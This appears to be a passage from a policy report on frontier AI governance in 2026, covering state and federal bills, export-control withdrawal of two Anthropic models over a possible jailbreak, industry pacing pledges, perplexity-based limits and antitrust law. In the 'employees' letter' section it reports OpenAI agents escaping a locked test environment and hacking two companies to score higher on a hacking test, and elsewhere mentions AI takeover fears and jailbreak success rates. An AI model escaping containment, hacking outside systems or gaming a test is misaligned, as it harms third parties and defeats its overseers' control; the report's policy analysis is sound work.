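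Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the three states' emphasis on transparency, arguing that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. California may soon go further. On 18 November a report commissioned by its governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended giving the state the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, and to order emergency shutdowns. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, consider the states the best hope for fast action. Because most American frontier developers are in California, the state could come close to imposing a common rule on the leading developers without waiting for Congress.

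### Federal attempts to override the states

Federal law overrides conflicting state law (pre-emption), so Congress can cancel state AI laws without replacing them. In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and a Senate committee tied it to federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it.

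President Trump tried another route in December 2025, with an executive order against state AI laws. The order required the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" ones by 11 March 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress to override it.

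In June 2026 the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte circulated a House draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group complaining that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding duties on transparency, audits or incident reporting. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered another proposal, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework so far but harmful on balance because of its sweeping pre-emption of state laws.

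A weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws would leave companies less regulated than they are now, so having a single government in charge is not necessarily the advantage assumed in the few-actors argument. By December, however, all three main federal bills left stronger state laws in force.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which companies would let the government review new models before release. Under Section 3(c), the order does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, identifies this as the most important clause. According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have required licences without authority from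 Congress, and courts would have blocked an attempt.

US export law already gave the administration some authority of this kind. On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. The bureau cited a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop the models from helping hackers. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national can legally count as an export even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone until 1 July. Graylin and Rosenwasser say this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model.

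OpenAI faced pressure too. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

US officials can therefore restrict an American company's best models almost overnight, without a new law. Companies would find such orders hard to challenge, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review. But export law is poorly suited to AI safety. If Anthropic had been able to check nationalities, it could have kept selling the models to Americans, however dangerous they were. The order restricted access to two finished models but did not limit the training of new ones.

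Critics also questioned the government's motives. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the intervention arbitrary and suggests that it had more to do with the administration's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the result as a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. Companies cannot plan their safety work around rules they have not seen, or be sure that those rules bind their competitors equally.

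The day after the order, the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised that customers anywhere could download it. Graylin and Rosenwasser present the release as a response to the order. Zhipu must have trained the model well before 12 June, so the order could have affected only the timing and advertising of the release. Even so, customers who lost access to Claude could turn to a model that Washington could not practically withdraw.

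### What three federal bills would let the government block

Three bills before Congress at the start of December 2026 would give the government clearer powers. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for testing advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
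| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| What the government could block | A model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The release of any advanced model without approval | The release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Who would test models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
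| Limits on the pace of development | No general limit | No general limit | The government could set them |

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and renewing it would require a new finding. A catastrophe means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Ignoring an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

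These powers suit an emergency better than a slowdown. The secretary would have to justify each order with evidence about a particular model, so a company could keep advancing until its model looked imminently dangerous. The July version would also have made this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on those grounds. To repeat the June order for such a risk, they would have had to give reasons that the company could contest before a judge.

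The FRONTIER Act would cover any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which would probably include a Chinese company that sold access to Americans. But its threshold is again 10²⁶ operations, and in the July version the regulator could raise that figure but not lower it. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵.

The MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before a release. But release approval alone does not cover models that companies use only internally, and internal AI systems are doing much of the work that speeds up AI research. The SAFE AI Act addresses this by having government evaluators test models before internal use as well.

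The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a common rule. It would let CAISI, the government's testing centre, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the resources that go into new models. CAISI could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that companies would face civil penalties and that states could adopt stricter rules. Emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, which is more than twice as long as the present American lead over China. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the limits on pace could not begin before the middle of 2028.

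Any of these systems would need enough staff to run it. In its comments on OpenAI's June regulatory blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a testing requirement would be effective only if CAISI could keep up with every release. It suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than private assessors.

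Having fewer developers would make CAISI's work easier, but a well-funded agency could manage five or ten. As a rough calculation, if each of five companies released a model every eight weeks and each review took 30 days, CAISI would have about three reviews under way at any time. With ten companies, it would have between five and six.

### Whether a company could leave the United States

Companies sometimes threaten to leave places that regulate them. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the bloc's planned AI law, then said days later that it had no plans to leave. Leaving the EU would have meant giving up a foreign market, which is far easier than moving a whole company out of the United States.

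*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that the president could block a move abroad without asking Congress. Moving chips abroad counts as exporting them, so export rules would apply. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) also lets the president freeze assets and block transactions that involve foreigners if he declares an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. A company would need to move millions of chips, far more than the few thousand that smugglers often move at a time. It would also lose its American banks, investors and cloud providers, and the US government could press chipmakers worldwide not to supply it.

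A company that left its American data centres behind would fall behind its competitors. Losing 72 per cent of its compute, roughly the American share of the world's total, would set it back about 11 months by the formula based on Amodei's fourfold figure. A company with 90 per cent of its compute in the United States would be set back about 20 months. By comparison, Anthropic was only three weeks ahead of OpenAI in early August 2026.

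Redwood's analysis is less convincing about the government's motives. Redwood assumes that the president would want to stop a company from leaving, with good reason, since a departure would make worldwide news and damage American leadership in AI. But Redwood also expects that companies might want to leave because of strict regulation. If Congress or California had imposed that regulation against the president's wishes, he might prefer to help the company fight it.

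Redwood Research says it found no good estimates of where each frontier company's compute is. Judging by the national total, most of it is probably in the United States, but one company could be an exception. Companies could also place more of their new data centres abroad over several years. The abandoned diffusion rule would have required companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States. Redwood expects officials to resist a gradual move too, though it would give them no single dramatic event to react to.

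IEEPA also has a gap, since it does not let the president restrict the exchange of information and informational materials. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A company might argue that model weights are information. Export law would still apply to the weights, but the company could dispute the broader freeze on its transactions.

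Employees can leave the United States even if their company cannot. Redwood doubts that departing staff would remember enough to compete with the companies they left. Anthropic's history suggests otherwise, since former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 and its Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 three years later. They relied on American money and chips, but a group that settled in London or Paris could also buy advanced chips under the present rules, unless the US government decided to stop it. US law therefore has a firmer hold on existing companies than on the people who might start new ones.

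### Lobbying and the will to regulate

Legal power has little effect if officials choose not to use it. After the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law, President Trump put off enforcing it for about a year while he arranged a sale.

Having few companies may also make regulation harder to pass. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. If three rich AI companies can agree on safety measures more easily than ten, they can also agree more easily to oppose a law. Opposing one takes little money by their standards. The political fund Leading the Future started in 2025 with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation, some of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The United States receives that much private AI investment about every three hours.

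So far, the money has not bought control of the debate. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) found that political funds supporting AI safety had become a major force in the midterm elections. The companies also disagree among themselves, which weakens their collective influence.

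Even a company that asks for regulation may seek a mild version. In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it harder to block a dangerous model. Amodei called for stronger measures in November.

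Officials who value the American lead for its own sake have another reason to hold back. RANE warned that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and hand Chinese companies a victory. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that Congress was far from a consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. Democrats will control Congress from January, but overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

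Amodei argued in 2025 that a longer lead over China would make safety legislation easier to pass. American politics in 2026 does not fit that prediction well. According to Bullock, the White House began to take AI's risks more seriously after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. The lead was then about eight months, little different from the end of 2025, when Trump was trying to stop the states from regulating AI. Evidence that a model could break into computer systems seems to have influenced officials more than any change in the lead. A longer lead might still make a bill easier to pass once lawmakers are worried.

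### Regulation in Europe and China

The European Union regulates frontier developers although none of the three leading companies is based there. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Developers of the most powerful models must assess risks, test how their models respond to attacks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine is $15 million, which is 15 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

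The EU presumes that a model is in the most powerful class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate models below that figure, so it can include efficient Chinese ones. Although the thresholds differ, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state and international rules are converging on a basic requirement that developers adopt and publish safety frameworks.

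Europe can demand safety tests from nearly every company that wants European customers, but it cannot stop training runs abroad. A company can keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its Llama models in 2024, and continue developing it in the United States. It can also use its strongest models internally without offering them to Europeans.

Since 2023, China has required AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the government before they are offered to the Chinese public. By the end of 2025, more than 700 large models had done so. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as proof that reviews before release need not hold back an AI industry, and that American companies can no longer use China as an excuse to avoid regulation. The comparison is only partly fair, because Chinese reviewers look largely for politically forbidden content, so a model can pass and still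 be dangerous in the ways that worry American legislators. The rules also exempt models that a company uses only for research or offers only abroad.

The Chinese government has other ways to control Chinese developers. In 2026 it kept them from importing most of the H200s that the US had licensed, which slowed their progress. It could probably make DeepSeek and Alibaba slow down at least as easily as the US government could make OpenAI do so. Each of the eight developers at or near the frontier is therefore subject to a government that could slow it down, but no single government can slow down all eight.

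## Attempts in 2026 to coordinate among the leading companies

The leading American companies could also agree to slow down, without waiting for a law. According to the few-actors argument, a small group should find this easier than a large one. In the second half of 2026, the heads of most of these companies said publicly that AI development might have to slow. By early December, they had agreed to audits but not to any limit on its speed.

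| Date | Initiative | Who took on an obligation | What they promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Letter from AI company employees | Nobody | Nothing; the signers asked the US government for help |
| 12 September | First essay on pacing by Anthropic's chief executive | Anthropic | To let outside evaluators work inside the company |
| 29 September | White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal controls, audits and board oversight |
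| November | Second essay on pacing | Anthropic | A 14-day wait before a much stronger model helps build the next, and a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining |
| 22 and 30 November | OpenAI's proposals for shared limits | Nobody | Nothing yet |

### The employees' letter

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked testing environment. They reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a test of hacking skills. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

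A week later, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools for a verifiable slowdown, in case one became necessary. The letter is one sentence long (Notebookcheck, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*). *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller developers. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the total had passed 1,200 by the next day. The signers include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

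People who disagreed about whether to slow down now could all sign the letter, which helps explain why so many did. OpenAI also supported it as a company. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's statement that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Mowshowitz argued that companies and governments must prepare early, because they will not have time to set up cooperation once they need it.

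The letter was not binding, and it left each company's incentives unchanged. Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would gain from restraint but each loses by holding back alone. Reliable tools for verifying a slowdown could change those incentives, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm has good reason to stop first if its rivals will quickly notice and follow.

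### Amodei's plan of September

On 12 September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. Second, he feared a repeat of the OpenAI incident with stronger models. Within 6 to 12 months, he wrote, a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

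Amodei had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now thought that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like that of its own employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
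3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

The United States would keep its export controls while it talked to China. Amodei wrote that the United States could take part in a coordinated slowdown without losing its lead. That depends on Chinese developers slowing down too, because an eight-month lead would last through a one-year delay only if they get at least a third of their progress from copying.

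Only Anthropic took on an obligation, and only for the first step. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The evaluators would be well placed to notice if Anthropic broke a promise, but its competitors would have to rely on the evaluators' word. METR's published assessment of Anthropic's pace had this weakness because the company redacted parts of it.

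Other leaders responded within days. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported on 14 September that the heads of some of the largest AI companies had joined the call, including Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which would probably sell fewer chips if frontier developers slowed down, disagreed.

Companies that support pacing can still disagree about whether a particular project should go ahead. On 21 September OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for national and international standards, common measurements and rules for reporting incidents, with the United States taking the lead. It also listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. OpenAI wants to use such a system to work on safety and to keep people involved as AI improves itself. Amodei, however, regards AI that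 builds better AI as the main reason to slow down.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the companies at the meeting. The companies promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) also reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

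Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* reports that the accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules. If an auditor found that a company had ignored its own controls, the accord itself would give the government no legal power to punish the company. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding.

The accord does not limit speed, so a company could double its pace and still pass every audit. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Mark Zuckerberg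 of Meta said the public needs to be confident that the technology works as intended. Audits can help build that confidence at any pace of development.

In November Amodei wrote that the accord had recommended steps for the whole industry similar to the embedded evaluators in his plan. The companies and the government had agreed on these terms only 17 days after his first essay, but they left out his proposal for joint limits on speed.

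### The second essay and Anthropic's own steps

Amodei's November essay is mostly about legislation. It sets out five principles for a law:

- risk assessments,
- testing and auditing,
- embedded evaluators,
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and
- pacing of the frontier as a whole.

In September Amodei had suggested that companies coordinate with government support. Now he wanted Congress to require the same conduct of all of them, which would make an agreement unnecessary. He still opposed a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

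By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, adopted its own 14-day wait, and postponed the pretraining of its next model. The evaluators could check the wait and the postponement against company records. Competitors could not easily check either, because outsiders don't see when a company starts using a model internally or when it planned to begin a training run.

Amodei hopes that other companies will copy such steps without an agreement. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few of these messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This probably works better when there are few employers, since the same researchers tend to apply to all of them. But it works best for practices that attract staff without much burden on the company,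 and a company that slowed down for long could lose its place at the frontier.

Amodei acknowledges that leading gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the added influence is not worth the acceleration. In his view, even Anthropic's best practices fall far short of what is needed, and he notes that a company in second place can also set an example.

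### A common measure of progress

Companies that want to limit progress together need a way to measure it. On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage that it has not seen and records the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Then

loss = the average of −ln p, and perplexity = exp(loss)

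A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a loss of 2.30 and a perplexity of 10, which is the same uncertainty as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. If the probability rises to one in eight, the loss falls to 2.08 and the perplexity to 8. A lower score on either measure means a better model.

Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and each would promise not to pass a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. He also published OpenAI's scores, although this gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position.

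Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on perplexity would also cover progress from better algorithms. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought perplexity was much better than compute alone for this reason, but was unsure whether it was the right measure.

Altman and Greg Brockman made the idea company policy on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. But they did not say where that limit should be set, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't, as Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits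 on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The proposal therefore does not yet bind any company, including OpenAI.

OpenAI's main argument for shared limits is that careful companies otherwise fall behind. The company says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, "at a real competitive cost". This suggests that its rivals did not pause.

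Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, publishing the company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but warned that it has drawbacks as a basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve scientific problems or write code, so a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models at that stage.

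Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight models did, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If this also held for the leading American models, a limit on perplexity would cut their progress from about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index to about 7. This estimate is rough, and the real effect could be smaller because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

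The limit would also be difficult to enforce. Companies divide text into tokens in different ways, so an auditor would have to measure loss per character rather than per token. The test passages would have to stay secret, or a company could leave similar text out of its training data so that the test understated its model's ability. And the auditor would need to be sure that the company had handed over its best model.

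### Reactions in Washington and Beijing

President Trump has said that a slowdown would help China, and it would if only American companies slowed down. But his administration's export policy could have a similar effect. If all of the roughly 880,000 chips it had licensed for China by November reached the country, and each counted as one H100, they would add about 44 per cent to the stock China had at the end of 2025. By the formula based on Amodei's fourfold figure, that increase is worth a little over three months, or twice as much as Anthropic's six-week delay.

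According to Mowshowitz, Amodei responds to this objection that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He asks Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and a third export-control measure called Match. Export controls are thus part of his case for slowing down, as they were in 2025.

Beijing sees the American plans as an attempt to hold back China's rise. Amodei's plan is easy to read that way because it asks China to cooperate on safety while the United States continues to deny it chips. In its May policy paper, Anthropic also described a lead as necessary for getting "favorable terms" with authoritarian states. Chinese officials have little reason to believe that a slowdown on those terms would benefit their country.

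Even so, the controls have not prevented all cooperation. During a state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. A hotline would commit either government to much less than a slowdown would, because it restricts nobody's research and each side decides what to report.

Chinese developers would also have to change more than American ones to meet a common safety standard. Anthropic wrote that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. It cited a CAISI test in which one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

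Anthropic, a leading supporter of export controls, believes that a full slowdown would need AI companies in several countries to take part. This is a concession, because an agreement among American developers would be enough if the controls had left only them at the frontier.

### The antitrust risk

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts treat competitors' agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal whatever the reason, and judge many other agreements by their effect on competition. A company can face criminal fines of $100 million or more, and customers who sue can recover three times their losses.

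Safety is a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court said such arguments were for Congress to consider.

Agreements about the pace of innovation can also be illegal. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, accusing them of agreeing not to compete in developing equipment to reduce exhaust pollution, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike these carmakers, who held back technology that would have protected the public, AI companies would be holding back technology they consider dangerous. But their customers would still lose useful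 products, and a judge might suspect the companies of wanting higher prices.

Even a small risk of prosecution can discourage companies from cooperating. Anthropic has asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows, and Amodei called some forms of joint pacing "legally challenging". An agreement should be easier to reach among a small number of companies, but it would also look more suspicious, because competition authorities watch industries with few companies most closely.

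Companies have several lawful ways to coordinate. They can lobby together for a law that binds them all, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that antitrust law does not forbid joint lobbying. They can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, although its answer does not stop customers or states from suing. The Defense Production Act also gives companies an antitrust defence if they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. The government used this procedure for medical supplies in 2020, but the law is meant to support national defence, so using it to slow an industry would stretch its purpose.

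A company may also limit itself without any agreement with its rivals, which is why Anthropic's waiting period is lawful. Pachocki's proposal that each company adopt the limits individually is less risky than a contract. It could still cause legal trouble if the companies settled the limits in private and each acted only because the others had promised to do the same.

### The charge of regulatory capture

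David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, criticized Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture, in which companies use regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic who wants more regulation, raised a related concern. He agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that when Amodei proposed a slowdown, Anthropic was in the lead and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slowed every company in proportion would keep the current leader ahead.

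Some details of Amodei's plan count against this charge. Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and this would first affect the company with the strongest model, while its competitors could keep working. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. A company seeking protection would more likely ask Congress to override the states and limit its liability.

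The charge is more convincing for export controls, which hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and do Anthropic little harm. The controls might still be good policy, but Anthropic's support is weak evidence of that. Its offer to delay its own models is better evidence that it takes the danger seriously, though six weeks is a modest sacrifice. In October, Anthropic sent lawmakers a draft bill that Hashim judged weaker than the FRONTIER Act, so the text of any law the company supports deserves scrutiny.

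### How much the small number helped

There were few enough companies that their leaders could meet around one table at the White House and respond to one another quickly. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures, and Kaplan published Anthropic's 12 days later. Between the two publications, Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had, according to Mowshowitz. Companies are more likely to match each other's disclosures when there are only two or three of them and each knows outsiders are comparing it with the others.

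But there were just as few leading companies in January, when Hassabis and Amodei both said they would prefer a joint pause. No joint action followed. The main changes between then and September were the attack by OpenAI's agents and the growing speed of AI research. As with the first limits on long-range missiles, fear seems to have mattered more than the number of parties.

The small number of companies also did not help them agree on what to limit. The sellers in the Exeter experiments had to agree on only a single price and could see at once who had broken the agreement. AI companies have no accepted measure of speed and cannot see inside one another's data centres. Pachocki's perplexity limits and Amodei's evaluators are attempts to provide a measure and a way to check compliance, and neither depends much on whether three or six companies take part.

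Export controls probably did little to keep the group small. All the companies at the White House meeting were American, and most would have had the money and staff to develop frontier models regardless of which chips China could buy. A White House accord would have been unlikely to include Chinese companies anyway. The controls may have made the American leaders more willing to discuss a slowdown, since Amodei's argument that the United States has room to slow down relies on its lead over China. None of the other leaders has promised any slowdown.
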